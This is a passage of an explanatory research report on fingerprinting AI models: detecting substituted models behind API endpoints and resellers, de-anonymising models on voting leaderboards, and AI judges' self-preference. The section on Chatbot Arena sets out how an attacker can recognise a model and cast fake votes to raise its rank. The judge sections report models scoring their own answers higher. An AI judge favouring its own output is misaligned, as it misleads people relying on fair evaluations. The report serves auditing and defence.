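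The most likely reason the Kimi K2.5 endpoint matched the older Kimi K2 is that its host had turned reasoning off. The endpoint answered at once, while other hosts' endpoints reasoned on every call. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the other hosts, all three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2. Sending his own system prompt cut the 19 extra tokens to one, which suggests that it had replaced a default prompt, but the match didn't change. The test can't rule out that the host was serving Kimi K2 instead, but both models come from the same vendor, Moonshot AI.

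The Mistral Small 3.2 endpoint was Mistral's own. The company may have been serving a newer release under the old name, or a fixed, hidden 12-token text may have changed the answers. Token counts can't show which explanation is right because the two releases share a tokenizer. In one of the later runs, the best match changed to Mixtral 8x22B, which is also a Mistral model.

An investigator would have had the most trouble identifying the vendor behind the endpoint labelled DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its best match was Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B in the audit and xAI's Grok 4.5 in both later runs. The 79 extra tokens don't explain the mismatch, because two other hosts had the same surplus and still matched DeepSeek V4 Flash. The endpoint also produced much longer reasoning than the one Parikh compared it with. He concluded that the evidence pointed away from the claimed weights, but he couldn't say which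 model the endpoint served.

Faulty reference profiles could have produced such results. Parikh had let OpenRouter choose the host when he built the profiles, so some reference answers came from the endpoints he later questioned. He estimated that those endpoints supplied 17% of the Mistral Small 3.2 profile. When he replaced the profiles with answers from other hosts that had matched, all four mismatches remained. Of the 91 matching endpoints he could recheck, 90 still matched. The exception was a GLM 4.7 endpoint, for which GLM 4.7 ranked just behind a Qwen model.

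### Why a test for any difference flags more endpoints

Other audits report problems at a much higher rate than four endpoints in 96. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. It checked whether each endpoint's answers came from exactly the same distribution as the reference model's, not which model the endpoint most resembled.

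Their test collects several continuations of the same text from the endpoint and from the reference weights. It then measures the similarity *k* of two continuations by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If $x$ and $x'$ come from the reference and $y$ and $y'$ from the endpoint, the test estimates

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

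where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the two sources have the same distribution, continuations from different sources are as similar as continuations from one source, and the result is zero. A result too large to be chance means that something differs.

A difference can arise, for example, because a host stores the weights at lower precision to save money (quantization) or adds a hidden statistical mark to the text. Even light extra training can cause a detectable difference. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model for only 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time.

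Suppose a reference model answers "blue" 70% of the time, a slightly altered copy of it 65%, and a rival model 50%. With 2,000 answers from each, a test for any difference would usually detect that the copy differs from the reference. An identification test would almost certainly match the copy to the reference, because 65% is closer to 70% than to 50%. Both results would be correct, and collecting more answers would make both more likely.

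Parikh's audit shows this with real data. He used the same answers to test whether each endpoint differed from other hosts of the same model. The test flagged 22 endpoints, but 18 of them still matched the model they claimed to serve. Some of the 18 may have been flagged because they were compared with an endpoint serving the wrong model. Both genuine Maverick endpoints failed the test, and the answers he compared them with included those from the endpoint serving Gemma.

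Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that were supposed to run the same model. They attribute this to quantization and to differences in the low-level code that runs the model. Treating every such flag as a substitution would therefore mean accusing many honest hosts.

The size of a difference doesn't reveal its cause either. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. They don't conclude that Perplexity had swapped the model, and the samples suggest only that its version gave less varied answers.

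### What the gateway studies found

A gateway gives customers access to several vendors' models through one account, and some gateways are unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these resellers shadow APIs and found 17 of them used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers with LLMmap, a trained network that identifies models using specially written queries. For 11 endpoints (46%), the best match was not the advertised model. For example, two endpoints that advertised GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

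This 46% failure rate is far above Parikh's 4%, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Parikh tested open models on a marketplace that discloses its hosts, while these resellers mostly sold access to closed models without saying where it came from. The failure rate is also lower if only the vendor matters. In 7 of the 11 failures, the best match was another model from the advertised vendor, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the match pointed to a different vendor for only 4 of the 24 endpoints.

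The researchers also checked their tools on six endpoints of their own, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the claimed model 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues' test had a similar false-alarm rate (4.7%) but missed 18.7% of the substitutions. A test for any difference can also miss a real substitution when it has too few answers or the substitute writes much like the original.

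A correct match doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers cut the model's reasoning to save money. If auditors tested such an endpoint, the scores they published could be very different from those of Google's service.

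Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, classified individual answers from ten gateways. When they asked for GPT-5, between 13% and 97% of the answers looked like GPT-5's, depending on the gateway. For OpenAI's own service, the share was 97%. A low share could mean that the gateway uses a different model for all or some requests, or changes the answers in another way.

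Their billing results also show that incorrect billing and model substitution are separate problems. One gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, but 90% of its answers still looked like GPT-4o's. The gateway with the lowest share of answers that looked like GPT-4o's, 47%, charged exactly the correct amount.

Sending only some requests elsewhere is especially hard to detect. If a gateway diverts a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests to a second model, its answers follow

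$$Q = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the advertised model and $R$ that of the other. When $\epsilon$ is small, the advertised model will usually remain the best match overall. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, looks instead for individual answers that the advertised model would seldom give. It asks for random numbers and strings, and it caught a 30% diversion 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. Those figures cover only pairs of models that the method could tell apart reasonably well.

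### Hidden prompts, reasoning settings and new versions

A hidden system prompt moves a model's answers away from that model's profile, which shrinks its lead over other models. If enough of the new answers happen to be common in another model's profile, that model scores highest instead, as it sometimes did with Parikh's one-sentence prompts.

System prompts cause many more errors in tests that check for any difference between two models. Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models with unchanged weights. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged the models as different 67% of the time, and another test based on wording did so 53% of the time. The error rate was only 7% for a test based on tool choices, presumably because an instruction about tone changes the wording of most answers but rarely changes which calendar tool the model picks. The tool test still distinguished all 630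 pairs of different models, though these were fairly small open models.

Hidden text is common even when customers use the vendor's own model. Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens when he asked Grok 4.7 "What is today's date?", compared with 12 for GPT-4o. He couldn't see the added text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had put it there. His profile of Grok 4.7 therefore describes the model together with that text, and an auditor with more direct access might get different answers.

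Token counts don't reveal all hidden information, either. Five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, gave the correct date although the bills showed no extra tokens.

The reasoning setting can change the best match too, as it apparently did for Kimi K2.5. This setting often varies between hosts. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every call, three never did and one did on 38% of calls. An investigator can reduce this problem by profiling each model with reasoning on and off.

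Updates make old profiles unreliable because a new version may give answers that its predecessor never gave. Suppose the old version named gouda in all eight tries and the new one says "brie", which a rival model gave in four of its eight tries. If the models had named 30 different cheeses in total, that single answer would favour the rival by 41 to 1, or 3.7 nats, under Parikh's formula. The old profile can still be the best match if most other answers stay the same.

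How much a model's writing changes between versions depends partly on the vendor. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 wrote similar text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4 did not. Bruckner recommends collecting new reference answers after updates, but he didn't measure how far the answers drift over many months.

When the right model has no profile, the method needs a way to reject every model on its list. Lin and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 24 models, so that all of them could return "no". They tested five models that weren't on the list, and the classifiers matched none of them to a listed model. That is a small test, and larger ones by Yan and colleagues did produce false matches.

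### How many false matches to expect

False matches add up when an investigator tests candidates one at a time and accepts any that look close enough. Suppose a test wrongly matches 5% of the models it should reject, and the investigator uses it on 40 candidates. If the true model is among them, the other 39 will produce 39 × 0.05 = 1.95 false matches on average. Even if the test always accepts the true model, only about one match in three will be right.

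If the true model isn't on the list, the investigator should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 matches, all of them false. Assuming that the errors are independent, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%.$$

So finding a match says very little about whether the right model was on the list.

Finding exactly one match isn't much more convincing. If the true model is on the list, the chance that it is the only match is $0.95^{39}$, or 13.5%. If it is missing, the chance of exactly one match is $40 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{39}$, or 27%, which is twice as high. So if the investigator initially thought the true model was as likely to be on the list as not, a single match has only a one in three chance of being correct.

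In practice the errors aren't independent, because models from the same family tend to match together. Several of the matches may therefore come from the same company, which can help someone who only wants to identify the vendor, but not if the true vendor is missing from the list.

An investigator testing 40 candidates can keep the expected number of false matches at 0.05 by using a stricter threshold, under which the test wrongly matches each candidate only 0.125% of the time. The investigator would then need more answers to avoid missing the true model. Independent evidence, such as token counts, can also help. A 5% false-match rate is less of a problem when the investigator has good reason to suspect one model in advance and tests only that one.

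### Reporting an attribution

Anyone who publishes an attribution should list the candidates they compared and say when and with what settings they collected the profiles. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the comparison ruled out a particular company or never included it.

An audit should also give the margin between the best match and the runner-up, and compare it with margins from cases where the answer is known. Raw odds can be badly misleading. In Parikh's audit, Qwen 3.8 27B beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 0.25 nats per question, or 24 nats over 96 questions. Taken literally, that means odds of about 26 billion to one in Qwen's favour, yet four days later the best match was Grok 4.5.

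An audit's findings should claim no more than the evidence supports. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues write that a match to a different model is "consistent with" substitution, without claiming to know the operator's intentions. An investigator who had compared Palmyra X5 with Qwen could say that the two models answer alike, but would need other evidence to say that Writer used Qwen's weights.

Finally, the investigator must be able to decline to name a vendor. When the answers from a diverted endpoint don't fit any known model well enough, IRIS reports that some requests went elsewhere and leaves the second model unnamed. Parikh reported the best match from each run for the DeepSeek endpoint but also left the served model unresolved.

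## Do blind leaderboards and blind judges stay blind?

Researchers have tested anonymity most thoroughly on leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The site turns the results of these "battles" into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends on the gap between their ratings, $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$:

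$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their battles against each other. If one wins more often than that, its rating rises. The rating measures quality only if voters are judging the answers. A voter who recognises a model can vote for it every time, however bad its answer is, and those votes raise its rating as much as votes for good answers do.

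### Recognising a model on Chatbot Arena

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found it easy to recognise a model. They first asked "Who are you?", and the answers revealed the right company or model family more than 90% of the time for each of the seven models they report. Chatbot Arena already discarded votes when an answer named the model, but an attacker might get around this by asking for the name in code.

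Their other method identified a model by how often it used each word. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models, then trained a simple classifier on the word counts to distinguish one target model from the rest. Half of the test answers came from the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On ordinary English prompts, the classifier was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models. Accuracy was even higher on prompts in other languages or about specialised subjects such as maths, and with the best prompts it exceeded 95% for most models. Using only the number of words in each answer still gave 67% to 78% accuracy.

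Recognition is harder on the real site because the target seldom appears. The leaderboard has well over a hundred models, so an attacker would meet any particular one in about 16 of every 1,000 battles. If the classifier gave a false alarm in 5% of the other battles, it would produce about 50 false recognitions, three times the number of real ones. But the votes from these false alarms would be spread over many models, so they would mostly add noise.

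Huang, Nasr and colleagues added fake votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones to estimate how many votes an attacker would need. They assumed that the classifier was right 95% of the time and that the attacker voted only after recognising the target.

| Change in rank | Attacker's votes | Battles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
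| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

GPT-4o was hard to move partly because it already had 77,509 votes. Models near the bottom had far fewer, so a few hundred fake votes could move them several places.

Without protections, the main cost of an attack would be about $440 to train the classifiers. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, the site began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

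The researchers also suggested ignoring or discounting votes on repeated prompts. An attacker would then have to train a new classifier for every battle, at about $2.20 each, and moving Gemini from second place to first would cost around $99,000.

Another suggestion was to look for users with unusual voting patterns. This caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who voted in line with the public rankings. The site could catch the second group by publishing slightly altered ratings and looking for users whose votes matched the errors. However, larger alterations would make the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

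These protections limit how many votes an attacker can cast, but they don't make the models harder to recognise. Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings this way, and the researchers tested their attack only in simulation.

Arena still bases its rankings on votes between anonymous models. It also lets people compare two models they choose by name, but according to its FAQ, those votes don't count.

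### Unreleased models under codenames

Vendors also use the leaderboard to test models before release, under codenames, and the real names stay hidden even after the vote. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to identify the providers behind codenamed models. They collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. This linked 64 unreleased models to ten providers, including 27 to Meta and 10 to Google.

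Another 14 models stayed unidentified. Asking a model who made it works only if its answers consistently name its maker. The researchers also couldn't have built reference profiles of these models elsewhere, because LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* defines an unreleased model as one with neither public weights nor a public service.

Some of the 64 attributions may be wrong, since models sometimes name the wrong company. The count of 27 Meta models is plausible, though, because they appeared in the month before Meta released Llama 4. Asking models who made them may also work less well now, since Xi describes newer anonymous models, such as Ox Alpha, as engineered not to reveal themselves.

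Singh and colleagues wanted the names because private testing can distort the rankings. A vendor could test many versions and publish only the best score, which would partly reflect luck. To show this, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the gap between the identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the site.

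Hiding which company made an answer can protect the vote, but it can also make the published ranking less trustworthy. Readers need to know how many versions the company tried.

Arena (2026) now has stricter rules for publishing an unreleased model's score. Under its policy, updated in April 2026, the vendor must give the site access to the model for at least 30 days and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score's publication. The score counts as preliminary until then. But according to the FAQ, a codenamed model reaches the public leaderboard only if it also meets the vendor's own criteria for release, so vendors can apparently still test versions whose scores readers never see.

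### Recognising image models

Leaderboards for image generators work in much the same way, except that voters usually can't choose the prompts. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* that this restriction makes the models hardly any harder to recognise, even though it prevents an attacker from preparing a classifier for a favourite prompt.

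Researchers took 280 prompts from a public leaderboard and generated more than 150,000 images with 22 models from eight companies. To identify which model made an unknown image, they sent its prompt to all 22 models and used an image encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for each model and chose the model whose average was closest to the unknown image's list.

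The method identified the correct model 91% of the time with 30 images per model, compared with 4.5% by chance, and placed it in the top three 97.5% of the time. It works because a model's pictures for one prompt tend to resemble one another more than they resemble other models' pictures. It also distinguishes closely related models. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (Naseh, Suri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with 19 models, it confused two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only about 3% of the time.

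The attack still works with fewer than 30 images from each model. Five from each gave about 85% accuracy and cost around $5.40 per identified picture, and one from each gave 62%.

Attackers who care about only one model have an easier task. With access to all the models, they could tell with 99% accuracy whether the target had made a picture. But always answering "no" would be right about 95% of the time if each model made an equal share of the pictures.

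Attackers who could query only their own model did much worse. At one setting, they recognised 65% of that model's images but also wrongly attributed 6% of other models' images to it. If 22 models were equally common, only about a third of the images they attributed to their model would have come from it.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues also tested a defence that slightly alters each picture before voters see it. A program looks for small changes that make the encoder's numbers for the picture less like those for the original and more like those for another model's picture. The weakest version lowered identification accuracy from 90% to 75%. Stronger versions lowered it to 54% and 46%, but they changed the pictures more visibly, which is a problem when people are voting on how the pictures look.

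Attackers might try to undo the changes, so the researchers tested adding random noise and running the pictures through an upscaling program. Against the weakest defence, both methods lowered accuracy further, to 69% and 72%. The researchers still warn that standard denoising can often reverse such defences.

A leaderboard could instead choose prompts that lead the models to make similar pictures. The models were harder to tell apart when asked for a logo or a city street than when asked for an oil painting or an anime portrait. But voters learn little from comparing two pictures that look nearly the same.

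### Can an AI judge tell who wrote an answer?

A human voter has to make an effort to identify a model, but an AI judge may recognise one from the text alone. Earlier tests found models rather bad at this. The newest models are much better, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). In that study, five models read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The guessing models saw one text at a time, with no list of candidates and no web access.

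| Guessing model | Right company: texts from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Right company: texts from the other eight | Exact model: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A Claude judge can usually identify text from Anthropic's models when asked, but it also attributes some text from other companies' models to Anthropic. The three best guessers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think these models may have learned Claude's style by training on its output. Anthropic has accused their makers of training on Claude's output.

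A judge like this can still work out where many of the answers came from after their names are removed. This doesn't show whether knowing the source affects its scores.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have often found that AI judges prefer their own answers to other models', a tendency called self-preference. They disagree about the cause. One explanation is that judges recognise their own writing and favour it. In support, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also showed stronger self-preference.

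A simpler explanation is that some judges write better answers than the models they judge. If a strong model answers 90% of questions correctly and a weak one answers 50%, the strong model should usually prefer its own answers. To rule this out, later studies looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this test is unfair. A judge that got a maths problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it, so its vote for its own answer could reflect confusion about the problem.

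To separate the two, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The measure of self-preference became

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge prefers its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge prefers another model's wrong answer}),$$

where both wrong answers compete against the same better one. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that other AI judges considered the answer worse.

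The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have reported.

The remaining 10.4% was spread unevenly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite preference on the same test. GPT-4 also preferred other models' weaker news summaries to its own, although Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference with news summaries.

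In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. Two other AI judges scored answers to 100 tasks from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of 20 models then compared its own answers with others from these pairs. Models saw each pair in both orders, and a vote counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

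LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose a given one 43% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42% for a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

A judge can show these biases without recognizing who wrote the answers. If it favors short answers and also writes short answers, it will tend to choose its own. The baseline corrects for how often a judge chooses consistently, but it can't remove a preference for the judge's own style. "Equal quality" also depends on two AI judges whose scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.66.

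Yang and colleagues had the judge compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choose the one that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but it doesn't show what caused the bias.

The evidence suggests that uncertainty and differences in quality explain much of the self-preference in older studies. Some judges still have a real bias for or against their own answers, but recognising their own writing is only one possible reason.

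### When the judge is told who made the answer

Chae and colleagues collected 300 selections of story elements made by models. These could be used to test whether models favour their own output when there is no writing style to recognise, although a statistical method could trace about half of the selections to the right model. Ten models each scored all 300 from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, with the sources hidden.

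Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also gave Kimi's selections high scores. Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

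With those two judges included, the same analysis gave a significant self-preference of 0.18 points. A further analysis of all ten judges, which let the effect vary from judge to judge, again found no significant average preference but considerable variation. The result is therefore good evidence against a general self-preference, but individual judges may still be biased.

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with one from another model that the judge had scored almost equally when blind. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so each description was true for half of the selections.

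Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model", and all ten judges showed this effect. Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect (0.02 points), nor did whether the label was true. Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "another" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

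The effect was smaller when the same models judged 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten to reduce differences in style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility, so it doesn't simply make a judge raise every score.

Neither experiment named a vendor, but an earlier one did. According to Chae and colleagues, Saraf and colleagues put true and false labels on blog posts and had three commercial models score the posts. The label "Claude" raised the scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

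### What removing the names still does

Removing the names is worthwhile even if a judge could guess them, because a label can change the score without the judge recognizing the model. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, false labels affected scores as much as true ones, and without labels the average self-preference largely disappeared.

To get this benefit, an auditor has to remove company names and phrases such as "your previous answer" or "a response from another AI", because those phrases were enough to shift scores.

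Blind scoring can't remove a judge's preference for a certain style or stop it from acting on a correct guess about the vendor. How much such guesses affect scores is still unclear. Desai and colleagues asked their models who had written each text, while Chae and colleagues gave their judges either selections with no model's wording or proposals that another model had rewritten. A judge scoring ordinary answers might recognise the vendor without being asked, and neither study tested whether its scores would then change.

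Hiding the names on a leaderboard mainly protects against the biases of honest voters. Most of them probably have no reason to train a classifier, so they can't easily favour a famous company unless they recognise its style. Someone who wants to cheat can still identify the models, so the site also needs logins and limits on voting.

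## Does rewriting the answers hide the model?

Even after an auditor removes the company names from a set of answers, a trained classifier or a good AI judge can often identify the source from the wording. To prevent this, the auditor could also change the answers, with edits ranging from stripping out the formatting to reducing each answer to a category. Rewriting hides much of a model's style, though far less from an investigator who has prepared for rewritten answers. It can't hide the choices and values that an audit measures without also changing the audit's results.

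### Removing names and formatting

The mildest option is to delete model and company names, headings, bullet points, bold type and emojis. This removes the clues a reader would notice first, but leaves the other words, their order and any recommendations.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how well altering the answers hides the model. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family. They altered the answers in several ways and used simple classifiers to guess which model had written each one. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

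| Answers | Accuracy from length, layout and punctuation | Accuracy from words and word fragments | Accuracy from all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Stripped | 25.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased | 48.1% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 23.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

The stripped answers had no formatting, capitals or punctuation, and most were also missing their first and last 15 words. Cutting the opening is sensible, because Sun and colleagues' classifiers were right about half the time when given only the first token. The model could still be identified from the remaining words about two-thirds of the time.

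How easily a model can be identified also depends on the kind of question. Modarres and colleagues used a classifier trained on other sets of prompts, which identified the model for 95.3% of answers that argued a case or gave advice but only 35.9% of answers that reworded a supplied passage, presumably because rewording left little room for the models' answers to differ. Audits of values mostly use questions that call for advice and judgement, so their transcripts are probably among the easiest to trace.

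### Replacing a few words

An auditor could also replace some words with synonyms. This alters the model's usual word choices but leaves most of its sentences and all of its argument unchanged.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested rewriting answers as a way to stop AI judges from favouring their own. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving a short reason for each choice. The same models then judged their own answers against a rival's. The most interesting cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

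Before the comparison, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. In a test with four other judges, Mistral Small 24B's rate of choosing the correct answer rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the other three improved by about three percentage points each. The improvement doesn't seem to come from making the judge's answers worse, since thirty annotators compared 500 answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality.

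This is weak evidence that synonyms can hide a model from an investigator. Among the four additional judges, recognition fell by only one to three percentage points. Two substitutions would probably have even less effect on a classifier that counts every word in a long answer.

Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges got better at picking out their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall again.

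Their explanation is that the answers still made different claims once their style was the same, and the judge chose the claim it agreed with. A judge that picks option B as correct will tend to prefer an answer that argues for B, and that answer is also a good guess when the judge is asked which one it wrote. This fits the finding by Roytburg and colleagues that much apparent self-preference comes from the judge getting the question wrong.

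Style still influenced the judges when it was available. In another test, the judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges were more likely to accept the correct option when they had written the explanation for it.

So an answer can reveal its author through both its wording and its content, and a paraphrase removes only some of the wording. The experiment doesn't test having a neutral third model rewrite both answers, which an auditor would be more likely to do. But a good paraphrase would still preserve the option.

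### Having a second model rewrite every answer

A full rewrite replaces most of the original wording and sentence structure but keeps the claims, the examples, the order of the argument and often the layout. In the paraphrases that Modarres and colleagues tested, length, layout and punctuation remained almost as revealing as before, because the rewriting model had instructions to keep the paragraphs and lists. To get the full benefit of rewriting, an auditor also has to strip the formatting.

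*Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) tested rewriting answers as a defence against identification by LLMmap, using nine small open models. Without the defence, LLMmap identified eight of the models in all 20 attempts and the ninth in 18.

In the defence, a second model, chosen at random from the other eight, rewrote each reply under instructions to disguise the source but keep the meaning. Of the seven versions of the instructions tested, the best reduced correct identification to 24.4% and the worst to 47.4%. Identification accuracy after rewriting also varied by original model, from 5% to 45%.

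They used cosine similarity to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The best instructions gave an average of 0.956, which suggests that the rewrites stayed on the same subject and made similar points. But cosine similarity isn't a good test for an audit. "Hold the patient overnight" and "don't hold the patient overnight" share nearly all their words and could score highly, although an auditor would record them as opposite decisions.

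Rewriting also requires another model call for every answer. It removes the original wording, so readers of the audit can no longer examine the phrase that led a scorer to call an answer evasive or rude.

The protection also weakens when an investigator can combine many tests. An identifier that names the right model 24.4% of the time is wrong on most single tests. But if its wrong guesses were spread evenly over the eight other models, it would name each of them only about 9% of the time. Over 100 tests on the same anonymous model, the right name would come up about 24 times and each of the others about nine times. Kurian and colleagues warn that such a pattern may emerge.

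### An identifier that expects the rewriting

The 24.4% is also hard to interpret because LLMmap was trained on ordinary replies, and the researchers report no test of a version trained on rewritten ones. An investigator who knows that an auditor rewrites answers can also rewrite answers from known models and train on the rewritten versions.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, shows how much difference this can make. Seven models wrote summaries of financial risks, and other models rewrote them in four ways. The same type of classifier, trained on different material, then predicted which model had written the original. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

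| Rewrite | Trained on originals only | Also trained on this kind of rewrite | Also trained on the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Imitation of human-written company filings | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Rewrite meant to evade identification | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The second column of results shows that paraphrasing left nearly all of the evidence in the text, but in a form that the classifier hadn't learned to use. An auditor who looked only at the first column might conclude that paraphrasing removes about half of the problem. Keeping the rewriting method secret wouldn't do much to hide the model, because training on the other kinds of rewrite worked almost as well in three of the four cases. All four methods reword text in fairly similar ways, though, and a very different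 method might transfer less well.

These figures are probably higher than an ordinary audit would produce, because Armstrong used one narrow type of text and had thousands of examples from each model. Modarres and colleagues used far fewer and more varied prompts, and reached 71.9% on paraphrased answers. Sun and colleagues, who also trained on paraphrased text, reached 91.4%, between the other two results. All three results are much higher than the 24.4% that Kurian and colleagues found with LLMmap, which was not trained on paraphrased text. Testing a defence only against an identifier like LLMmap therefore doesn't show whether it would work against one trained on paraphrased text.

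Publishing several models' answers to the same questions also makes the models easier to identify. Modarres and colleagues represented each answer as a list of numbers and subtracted the average of all eight models' answers to that prompt, which removed much of the question's influence. On the paraphrased and stripped answers, this raised accuracy from 41.9% to 59.4%.

### Hiding one model without imitating another

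Rewriting can also make a classifier confidently name the wrong company. Armstrong tested one that could decline to answer when it was unsure. It nearly always declined on paraphrased text, but when the rewrites imitated company filings, it gave a single, wrong name for 40.8% of the texts, and for 85.7% of one model's texts.

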